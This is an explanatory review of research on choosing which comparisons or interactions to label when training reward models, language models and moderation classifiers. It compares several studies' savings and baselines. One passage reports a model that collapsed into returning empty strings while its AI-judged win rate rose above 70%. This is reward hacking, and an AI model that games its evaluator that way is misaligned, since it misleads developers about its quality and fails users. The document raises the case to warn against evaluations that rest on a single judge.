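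Each head combines two small networks, one trained on the labels and one with fixed random weights. The fixed networks help keep the heads' predictions different where there are few labels. Together, the heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

The method doesn't need to generate more responses overall than offline training. As the paper describes it, each label involves about 32 responses, because the system also trains on an unlabelled prompt for every labelled one. That comes to roughly 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline training involves about four responses per label, or roughly 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

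### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The offline baseline collects every label on responses from the original model, fits a reward model to them, and only then trains the language model. As the language model improves, its responses become unlike the labelled ones, a problem the 2017 study also saw in Pong. The new method updates both models after every 64 labels, so it would have an advantage even if it chose its pairs at random.

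Asghari and colleagues tested that version too. Like the full method, it generates 16 responses to each prompt and updates after every batch, but it sends a random two for labelling. The difference between the two methods' win rates is the gain from selection. They plot both curves and conclude that online updating and selection each bring very large gains, but they quantify only the combined gain.

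The savings from online updating and from selection multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that online training with random pairs needed 40,000 labels to reach the same win rate. Online updating would then account for a fivefold saving and selection for a twofold one, so a developer that already retrains on fresh labels would gain only the twofold saving.

Online updating depended on a change to the training signal. The signal makes the language model more or less likely to write a response, and is based on $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that this response beats the other. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented this without slowing training. The constant plays no role in choosing which pairs get labels, but part of the tenfold gain depends on it.

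The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It is much larger than the model being trained, which makes its preferences harder to learn, and it adds random noise according to the Bradley–Terry formula. But unlike a person, it compares two long mathematical arguments as easily as two one-word answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing queries only for how informative they are can produce ones that people find hard to answer. If people make more mistakes on the pairs that selection favours, selection will save fewer labels with human labellers. The same reward model also judged the final win rates, so learning its quirks would raise a model's score.

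The paper also projects that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $b$ determines how quickly the win rate rises. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ selected ones grows in proportion to $n^{k}$, where $k$ is the new method's $b$ divided by the offline method's. Between 20,000 and a million selected labels, $n$ grows 50-fold while the offline equivalent grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, so $k$ must be about 2.2. If $k$ were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

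A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run used, so a small error in either curve would change the projection greatly. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

A large saving in labels can also correspond to a modest improvement in quality. If $b$ were 0.1 for offline training, ten times as many labels would reduce the share of comparisons the model loses from 40% to about 32%. When the baseline improves this slowly, any method that does slightly better will appear to save a huge number of labels.

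### Choosing prompts as well as responses

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used human labels and chose the prompt along with the responses. Its pool held about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries that people had already labelled, and each label stayed hidden until the method selected that comparison. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences about Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool.

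Selecting by uncertainty alone, using the mutual-information score BALD, did no better than random selection on the Reddit data, though it did help on the news articles. One reason was that BALD picked the same prompts repeatedly within a batch. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared in six or seven comparisons on average, and only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

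Melo and colleagues added a term that rewards variety. Their method picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right].$$

$U$ is the mutual information, and $\beta$ sets how much variety counts. $D(x)$ is large when few prompts in the pool resemble $x$, and $n(x)$ is the number of similar prompts already chosen. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. Each time the method picks a prompt, $n$ rises for its neighbours and their scores fall, without new labels or retraining. Almost every batch then contained only distinct prompts.

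The saving on Reddit summaries stayed between 31% and 33% when the embeddings came from language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of seven billion. With the larger models, BALD still did no better than random selection.

This is the best evidence that selection can save human labels, but it covers only one task, summarisation. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences, and did not train a language model with it. Selection might save fewer labels in a pool with fewer repeated prompts. Live traffic does contain repeats, but it also contains junk, and Melo and colleagues warn that their variety term could give high scores to nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the embedding space.

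### Paying only for the hard comparisons

A developer can also pay for labels on difficult comparisons and use a model to label the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes a nearly stream-based method of this kind. The method goes through a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses, and computes the difference between the rewards that the current model gives the two responses. If the difference is less than 1.5, which means the model gives the likelier winner less than about an 82% chance, the method obtains a label. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction.

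Each decision depends only on the current pair and a fixed threshold, as it would in a live stream. The number of labels is hard to predict, though. The rewards measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, so at first they are all zero and every pair gets a label. Labeling slows only as training pushes the rewards apart. Thresholds between 1.0 and 1.8 led to between 16,000 and 43,000 labels. Like uncertainty sampling, the rule also keeps selecting pairs with no clear winner.

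With the threshold at 1.5, the method used 32,000 labels and scored slightly higher on average across six benchmarks than training on all 62,000. But stopping the ordinary training early saved nearly as many labels:

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected labels only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
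| Selected labels plus the model's own | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ordinary training had achieved about 96% of its total improvement after 35,700 labels, so most of the later labels added little regardless of how the developer chose them. Selection without the model's own labels did slightly worse than stopping ordinary training early. The full method's lead came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, the full method scored 0.3 points lower on average than ordinary training with all the labels.

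Ji and colleagues also prove that the number of labels a related method needs doesn't grow with the length of the stream. That method measures uncertainty by how little information the labelled pairs provide about the difference between two responses. The practical version uses the predicted reward difference instead, and Ji and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't directly apply to it.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, used an ensemble to decide which prompts deserve a paid label. For each of 128 prompts, the current model writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward heads votes for its favourite. The entropy of the votes measures their disagreement. The system then splits the batch at the threshold $\tau$ that maximises

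$$w_0(\tau)\,w_1(\tau)\,\big(u_0(\tau) - u_1(\tau)\big)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts below and above the threshold and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. Prompts in the high-entropy group get a paid label. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair of responses about which it is most confident.

This threshold adapts to each batch but doesn't enforce a budget. The high-entropy group ranged from 19% to 66% of the batch. In one of the main experiments, on a one-billion-parameter model, the system used about 27,300 paid labels per run, compared with 64,000 for online training with random pairs. It used more than twice as much computation, but the increase was less than one GPU-hour per 1,000 labels saved.

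To isolate the effect of choosing prompts by disagreement, Singhal and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they sent the same proportion of prompts for paid labels but chose them at random. Averaged over three runs, choosing by disagreement produced a higher win rate than random choice at every label budget.

The study also gives a rough answer to the question Asghari and colleagues' paper leaves open, because its baseline was already online. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 40.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, after about 6,600 requested labels. Online training with random pairs needed 38,400 to score 40.5. That is nearly a sixfold saving, but it comes from one run of each method, and the labels the ensemble produced itself and the larger choice of responses contributed to it. On another test, Arena-Hard, neither method was clearly better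 than the original model.

The system may still have bought more labels than it needed. In a single run that always sent the most disputed 15% of prompts for paid labels, the one-billion-parameter model reached a 66% win rate with 10,400 labels. With the adaptive threshold, it had reached about 64% using roughly 27,000.

When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the free labels, the paid labeller disagreed with 24% of them, even though the ensemble had labelled only its most confident pair for each prompt. They trained the reward model on paid labels alone so that it wouldn't learn from its own mistakes, but trained the language model on both kinds.

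A reward model stood in for the paid labeller in these experiments, and it always gave the same answer to the same question. This makes it impossible to judge one part of the method, a filter that removes pairs on which opinion is likely to be evenly split. Removing the filter made little difference, but no pair could get mixed answers from this labeller. The filter might matter much more with human labellers.

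### How close the studies come to live traffic

| Study | What it selected | Baseline | Labels | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | Pairs of clips | Random pairs | Simulated in the comparison | Inconsistent |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two responses to a random prompt | Random pairs, same language model | Simulated | About 90% |
| Asghari and colleagues | Two responses to a random prompt | Offline training | Simulated | Over 90% |
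| Melo and colleagues | Prompt and responses together | Random selection from the pool | Human | 33% on Reddit, 68% on news |
| Ji and colleagues | Prompts with a fixed pair of responses | Labelling every pair | From an existing dataset | 48%, against 42% for stopping early |
| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts, then two responses | Online training with random pairs | Simulated | 57% on the smallest model |

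In a live system, the method of Asghari and colleagues would amount to choosing interactions at random and then selecting responses carefully. They list choosing prompts as future work. A developer could select both interactions and responses carefully, but the savings wouldn't necessarily multiply, because both kinds of selection may exclude the same uninformative comparisons.

Choosing responses may also take longer than a live user can wait, because the system has to generate 16, 20 or 100 responses before it can pick two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that keeping a person waiting for a query may be impractical. A developer can avoid the delay by saving the prompt, generating the alternatives later and sending them to a paid labeller, if the labeller can judge the responses without the user's context. Singhal and colleagues state that they did not study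 a deployed system that learns continually from its users' comparisons.

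## Why does random selection often do as well?

In some experiments, labels chosen by a query rule trained a model no better than the same number of random labels. Selection helps only if some labels are much more useful than others and the score can identify them. Suppose the usefulness of a label has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the candidates, and its correlation with the score is $\rho$. If usefulness and score both follow bell curves, labelling the highest-scoring of $k$ candidates gives an average usefulness of

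$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.77 for 16 candidates.

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, a perfect score makes the selected labels 88% more useful than random ones, and a score with a correlation of 0.36 makes them 32% more useful. If $\sigma$ is only a tenth of $\mu$, the weaker score makes them about 6% more useful, a difference most experiments are too small to detect.

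### Fresh responses may already be informative

When a system learns from responses its current version has just written, almost any pair may teach it something, because the responses show the faults it has now. That would make $\sigma$ small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers this explanation for an experiment in which selection failed.

One study trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The selective method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in predicted reward. The baseline chose pairs at random.

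AI judges supplied the labels and measured each model's win rate against its starting version. The judges were DeBERTa, a weak reward model, the stronger Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the largest model and the full-size GPT-5 as judge, random selection reached 54.7%, while the selective method reached 49.0%, no better than the starting model.

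Selection also made each cycle of choosing and training 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free. If an expert needs five minutes per comparison, three more minutes of computing would be well worth it, but only if they led to better labels.

Selection did seem to help Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. In the harmlessness task, random selection lowered the model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as the judge and by 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The random runs varied widely, and the average drop with Beaver is roughly what would happen if one run in three lost 29 points and the other two lost none. In one collapse with Beaver, the model ended up returning an empty string for all 16 test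 prompts while its win rate rose above 70%.

Active selection didn't prevent collapse on every task. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and in three with active selection, all three on general instructions. With three runs per combination, this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapse.

Oh and colleagues did not test their explanation by repeating the experiment with old responses. It also can't be the whole story, because Asghari and colleagues gained from selection over a baseline that used equally fresh responses. A simpler possibility is that the score was poor. It measured a prompt's uncertainty by

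$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big),$$

where $\pi(y^{(m)} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $m$-th of $M$ sampled responses. The logarithm adds up over the tokens in a response. A 200-token response with 1 bit of uncertainty per token therefore scores 200, and a 20-token response with 2 bits per token scores only 40. The rule favours prompts with long answers, whether or not the model has much to learn from them. Oh and colleagues tested no other selection method, so their result says little about ensembles.

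### Uncertain pairs can be poor training examples

A label can be informative about people's preferences and still be a poor training example. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 reward heads estimated each response's reward and its uncertainty, and a query rule picked two responses for an AI judge to score. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

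One study compared random pairs with several selection rules, including infomax, which picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It also introduced two rules for finding pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could beat the other most decisively, given the uncertainty.

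Suppose the ensemble estimates the reward of response A at between 1.8 and 2.2, B at between −2.2 and −1.8, and C at between −2.0 and 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C's chance of beating B could be from 45% to 96%, the widest range of the three pairs, so infomax compares C with B. If C wins, DPO trains the model to prefer a mediocre answer to a terrible one, without using the good answer, A. DeltaUCB compares A with B, because A's chance of winning could be as high as 98.8%.

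The table gives the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the responses each rule selected. The last two columns show the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, first for the DPO-trained model on four benchmarks and then for the reward model on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
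| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Infomax mostly picked responses from small, old models, whose erratic quality made their rewards hard to predict. Even the preferred responses in its pairs scored below the average response in a random pair. The reward model did better by 0.019 with infomax than with random pairs, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences within 0.02 as noise. On three other sets of prompts, the reward model did better with infomax on two and worse on one. The language model did worse with infomax than with random pairs on all four sets.

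Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures, although Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the number of labels needed. They tested whether a reward model could pick the best of 100 responses, so comparing the strongest candidates made sense. In DPO, however, a pair of excellent answers gives the model little indication of what to avoid.

The two rules that seek large gaps produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set of random ones, a much smaller reduction.

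A large gap also makes the label easy to predict, so much of this benefit may not require labels. Melikidze and colleagues tested a baseline that used no labels. It always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and counted the larger model's answer as better. This improved the language model by 0.137, more than either of their own rules did. It was much less useful for the reward model, at 0.100, which suggests that learning what people prefer requires more varied comparisons.

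The advantage over random pairs also depends on how the developer trains the language model. With SimPO, a related method, random pairs gave a gain of 0.166 and the two new rules gave 0.181 and 0.175. Those differences are no larger than the variation between repeated SimPO runs. Random selection needed a large dataset to match the new rules, though, so the rules could still save labels when the budget is small.

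### Ensembles can share their errors

Random selection can also do as well because the ensemble's uncertainty is a poor guide to where it is wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, reported an early failure of this kind. They used about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models with 417 million parameters. Each selective method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096 labels. None of the three methods (uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a version of Thompson sampling) did significantly better than random selection over five runs.

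To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were to blame, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate each ensemble's exact error on every comparison. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

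The ensemble members were probably too similar. Each was a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and each trained on a different random half of the labels. Gleave and Irving argue that staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels but also leaves the members with the same blind spots. They suggest training several separate language models or using thousands of members.

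Later work suggests that neither is always necessary. Asghari and colleagues used 100 heads that all shared one pretrained model, and the heads still provided a useful score, at least with simulated labels.

Label noise made the problem worse. Some comparisons of summaries were close to toss-ups and others were not. Gleave and Irving suspected that these differences masked the epistemic uncertainty that uncertainty sampling was supposed to find. Even with all the human labels, a model of this size agreed with the labellers only 62% of the time (±3 percentage points). An experiment with so much variation could easily miss a small benefit from selection.

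The comparisons may also have been about equally informative, in which case even a perfect way of scoring them would have gained little. But Melo and colleagues, using larger models, later needed fewer labels on the same kind of comparisons by selecting for both uncertainty and variety.

### Many people don't have one set of preferences

Simulated labellers usually follow a single reward function and make occasional random mistakes, but people can disagree consistently. If some labellers want a robot to move quickly and others want it to move smoothly, no single reward function can predict all their choices, however many labels are collected.

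In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested the same methods with both kinds of labels. They trained small reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each model started with eight labels and could receive 60 more. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, including an ensemble, dropout and a new method that updates its estimate after every label. Each had an active version, which chose pairs by mutual information (BALD), and a random version.

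With synthetic labels, roughly 5–15% of which were wrong, active selection significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods, including the ensemble. It helped the new method slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it did not help dropout. With crowd-sourced human labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods.

Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the number of labellers, since their method assumes one person with consistent preferences. There are other possible causes, because the human experiment also had fewer runs per task (five instead of 12), and every method, including the random versions, predicted the human labels badly. Choosing better questions won't help much when a model can't represent what its labellers want. The type of disagreement matters as well as the amount, as it does in the theoretical limits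 on noisy labels.

Even with synthetic labels, Zhou and Biyik's own method no longer benefited overall from active selection when they replaced mutual information with ensemble disagreement or entropy as the selection score. Agents trained with the different reward models also performed about equally well, even though some of the models were more accurate, so saving labels on the reward model may make no difference to the system that uses it.

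### What could explain the conflicting results?

Model size doesn't explain why selection helped in some studies and not in others. Asghari and colleagues found gains with a model of nine billion parameters, and Singhal and colleagues found them with models of one billion and eight billion. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with models of 1.7 to 7 billion. None of these studies trained a language model close to the size of the largest ones, so they can't show whether selection helps less as models improve.

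The choice of baseline explains part of the difference between the results of Asghari and colleagues and those of Oh and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving relative to offline training. Selection had a smaller but still visible benefit over their online baseline, so a fairer baseline would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

The number of candidates matters less than how much they differ. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with different groups of models supplying the responses, using double reversed Thompson sampling each time. Using all 30 models gave a gain of 0.112. The 15 largest gave only 0.017, but the five largest and five smallest together gave 0.090. This may also explain why Oh and colleagues had no success with pairs that had a large predicted difference in reward. Their candidates all came from one model, so even the largest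 difference may have been small.

Human labels seem to reduce the savings from active selection. The studies that report the largest savings used simulated labels that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which their reward models also assumed. Human labels don't always eliminate the savings, though, since Zhao and Jun and Melo and colleagues both beat random selection on human preference data. Simulated labels don't guarantee a gain either. Oh and colleagues used AI judges throughout and found no clear gain.

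How each system uses the labelled pairs best explains the results. Asghari and colleagues ask for labels on uncertain pairs to improve a reward model. They then train the language model on those pairs and on others, including the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the 16. The large reward gap in such pairs helps the language model learn. In the DPO experiments, every labelled pair had to serve both purposes. That would explain why infomax hurt Melikidze and colleagues' language model but not their reward model. It also fits the result of Ji and colleagues, who trained only on the uncertain pairs they had selected and did slightly worse than ordinary training stopped early.

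This doesn't explain the failures reported by Gleave and Irving and by Zhou and Biyik, who trained only reward models. Poor uncertainty estimates and inconsistent human labels are more likely causes. Nobody has yet run an experiment that changes only how the labelled pairs are used.

### What a fair comparison needs

Active and random selection should start from the same model, update it equally often and choose from the same candidates. Otherwise, active selection may appear to help when the benefit came from fresher or more varied responses.

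Random selection and the rule it is compared with should also get the same amount of tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the best one, but random selection had no settings to tune. If 12 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.011, the best will appear about 0.018 better than average. That is nearly all of infomax's lead over random selection for reward models.

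Melikidze and colleagues ran their two new rules five times each. For the language model, the average gains were 0.114 and 0.101, a little lower than in the main experiment but still more than twice the gain from random pairs. For the reward model, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection, although these runs may not have used the settings tuned for reward models.

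The judge that supplies the labels shouldn't be the only one to evaluate the result. The empty responses that Oh and colleagues reported would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the win rate. If the developer plans to use human labellers, people should supply at least some of the labels. The total cost should include the computing needed for selection.

A developer can run such a test on its own traffic by training one reward model on 1,000 selected labels and another on 1,000 random ones, then comparing them on a separate random set. If the two models disagree on 15% of that set, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 1,440 test labels, more than the 1,000 used to train each model. A developer that can collect 2,000 labels a day could run this test occasionally, but not for every score it might want to try.

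## How well does selection find rare failures in live traffic?

Selection can help more when labels mark rare failures than when they compare two responses. Almost any pair of fresh responses may teach a system something. But in the hypothetical system with 1,495 failures in a million interactions, 669 of every 670 random labels would be "no failure", which is what the failure classifier already predicted. If only failures taught the classifier anything, the standard deviation of a label's usefulness would be about 26 times the mean, compared with half the mean or a tenth of it in the earlier examples.

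Rarity also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 1% of acceptable interactions as failures. A random sample of 2,000 interactions would then produce about 20 false failures and 3 real ones, so most of the classifier's examples of failure would be wrong. A sample of 2,000 from the flagged interactions would produce about 18 false failures and 200 real ones. Labellers may also make more mistakes when failures are rare. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who look for offensive search advertisements at Google, report in *Enhancing User Safety* that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is inoffensive.

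Measuring the rate of a rare failure also takes many labels. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 failures, or about 17,000 random labels if 1 interaction in 670 fails. If 2,000 random labels include no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Selecting which interactions to label can reduce the number needed if the developer corrects for the unequal selection, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest.

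### OpenAI's experiment on production traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, reports one of the most direct tests of selection on an AI developer's own traffic. It describes how OpenAI trained its moderation classifier, which flags text in eight categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so labeling 2,000 random prompts would find about one case of either.

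The researchers compared selection with random choice by running the same procedure once with each:

1. They trained a classifier on the labels collected so far, starting with 6,000 examples from public datasets.
2. They tested it on about 5,500 samples of production traffic.
3. They used it to score another 500,000 production samples.
4. They chose about 2,000 of those for labelling, added them to the training data and started again, for three rounds in total.

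The selective version combined three kinds of sample. Some came from the pool at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic. Others came at random from samples that were likely to be undesired because they scored above a threshold in one of the categories. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was most uncertain.

To make the combined set more varied, Markov and colleagues then grouped samples by certain metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 samples would have 10 times the weight of a group of 100, instead of 100 times.

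The table shows the share of labelled samples in each category and the number of cases that 6,000 labels would contain at those rates. A sample can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Random | Selected | Cases in 6,000 random labels | Cases in 6,000 selected labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 | 17.1-fold |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 33 | 385 | 11.7-fold |
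| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 29 | 595 | 20.7-fold |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 15 | 256 | 17.1-fold |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 14 | 145 | 10.1-fold |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 10 | 185 | 18.2-fold |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 | 20.6-fold |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 | 22.3-fold |
| Any category | 3.4% | 40% | 206 | 2,428 | 11.8-fold |

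Selection makes the most practical difference for the categories at the bottom of the list. A classifier can learn very little about hateful threats from two examples, but 40 is a reasonable start, and finding that many by random selection would take about 134,000 labels. The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends on about two cases found by random selection. One more case would make it about 13-fold, and one fewer would make it about 40-fold.

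### How much the classifier improved

Finding more undesired text helps training only if it improves the classifier. Markov and colleagues measured improvement with the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired samples that the classifier flags. The area summarises both across all flagging thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the category's share of the samples.

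Selection improved this measure more than random choice did in every category. The paper reports an improvement of up to 10 times for rare categories. A tenfold gain is easier from a low starting point, which could be very low here. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic.

The test set was also small for such rare categories. If its 5,500 samples were a random draw from traffic, it would have contained about five cases of self-harm and two of hateful threats. Ranking one of those cases differently could change the score greatly. The improvement in every category is therefore better evidence than the size of the gain in any one.

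The experiment with public examples also showed how much labels from real traffic can help. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. The public examples were mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while production samples were much longer. But the experiment did not compare ways of choosing the production samples, so the gain can't be attributed to selection.

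### Likely failures or uncertain ones?

Markov and colleagues tested the mixture only as a whole, so the gain may have come from choosing samples that were likely to be undesired, and choosing uncertain ones may have added little.

The two criteria are hard to separate when failures are rare, because a score of 0.5 is already very high. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, half of the samples it scores at 0.5 are failures. For a failure that makes up 0.09% of traffic, that is more than 500 times the usual rate. Choosing uncertain samples would then find many failures even if uncertainty itself had no value.

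They differ more in how their labels change the classifier. For a logistic classifier, a "failure" label at a score of 0.95 produces a gradient only a tenth as large as at 0.5, because the classifier was already nearly certain. A "no failure" label at 0.95 produces a gradient almost twice as large as at 0.5. Labelling high-scoring samples therefore changes the classifier mainly by correcting false alarms, which uncertainty sampling passes over. Before release, OpenAI's testers found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Labelling high-scoring samples would reveal a mistake like this.

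*EviSearch* (2026) reports a test of a single score on a different task, in which AI agents extract data from clinical trial reports into a table and people review the cells where the agents disagree. Those cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of cells chosen at random raised it to 93.00%.

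Reviewing the cells where the agents disagreed therefore corrected about 2.7 times as many errors as random review. That is far below OpenAI's gains, but about 8% of the cells were wrong to begin with, and even a perfect score could have corrected only about six times as many errors as random review with that much effort. Many of the remaining errors were in cells that both agents had left empty. Checking those cells as well raised accuracy to 98.04%, but it brought the share of the table that reviewers read to 63.4%. Only about 6% of the additional cells contained errors, less than the average for the whole table.

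### Where the first examples come from

A classifier can flag a type of failure only if it can already detect it to some degree. OpenAI could start training its classifier with public examples of hate speech and threats, but some subcategories still had very few examples of undesired content after several rounds of selection. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the few real examples it had, asked it to write similar ones, and sent the results to labellers. For categories with almost no data, it instead used detailed instructions that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and when the events took place.

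These synthetic examples improved the classifier, but adding a large, noisy set twice the size of the existing training data made it worse.

Even for familiar failures, selection found only a small share of the cases. A pool of 500,000 samples with a self-harm rate of 0.09% contains about 450 cases, and each round labelled about 37 of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest resembled those 37 or were kinds the classifier had missed. It also tested selection on undesired text, which a labeller can usually recognise by reading. A wrong answer about tax law or a subtle bug in a program may be much harder to score and label.

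Once a developer has a few real failures, it can search for similar interactions. Kumar and colleagues looked for ads that become offensive only in combination with a search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. They linked ads that had similar images and landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label from known cases along the links. This can find ads with similar pictures but different wording. They used the enlarged set of labeled ads to find borderline combinations, and had people label several thousand of them.

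They also sampled ads that existing filters had rejected. A developer that labels only what reaches users will have few examples of what its filters already block, and a retrained model could stop recognising that content.

In a live test, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive combinations than the old one, with the same rate of false alarms. The search for similar ads may account for only a small part of that reduction, because Kumar and colleagues had also replaced the classifier with one trained on the predictions of a much larger model.

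Searching for similar cases can return thousands of copies of one fault. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google grouped similar ads, had a language model review one ad from each group and applied its decision to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than 1,000-fold, and the system still found twice the share of violations that an older model did. However, a mistake about the reviewed ad affects its whole group.

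### A few hundred expert labels

Google has also reported a much larger reduction in labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method for training language models to recognise ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in production traffic are clickbait.

A language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a written description of clickbait. The system then groups the ads under each label by similarity. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a benign one, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the collection. Some of the expert labels go into training and the rest into testing, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

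Krause and Chang measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is useful for rare failures because simple agreement can be misleading. If 5% of ads are clickbait, a model that calls every ad benign agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

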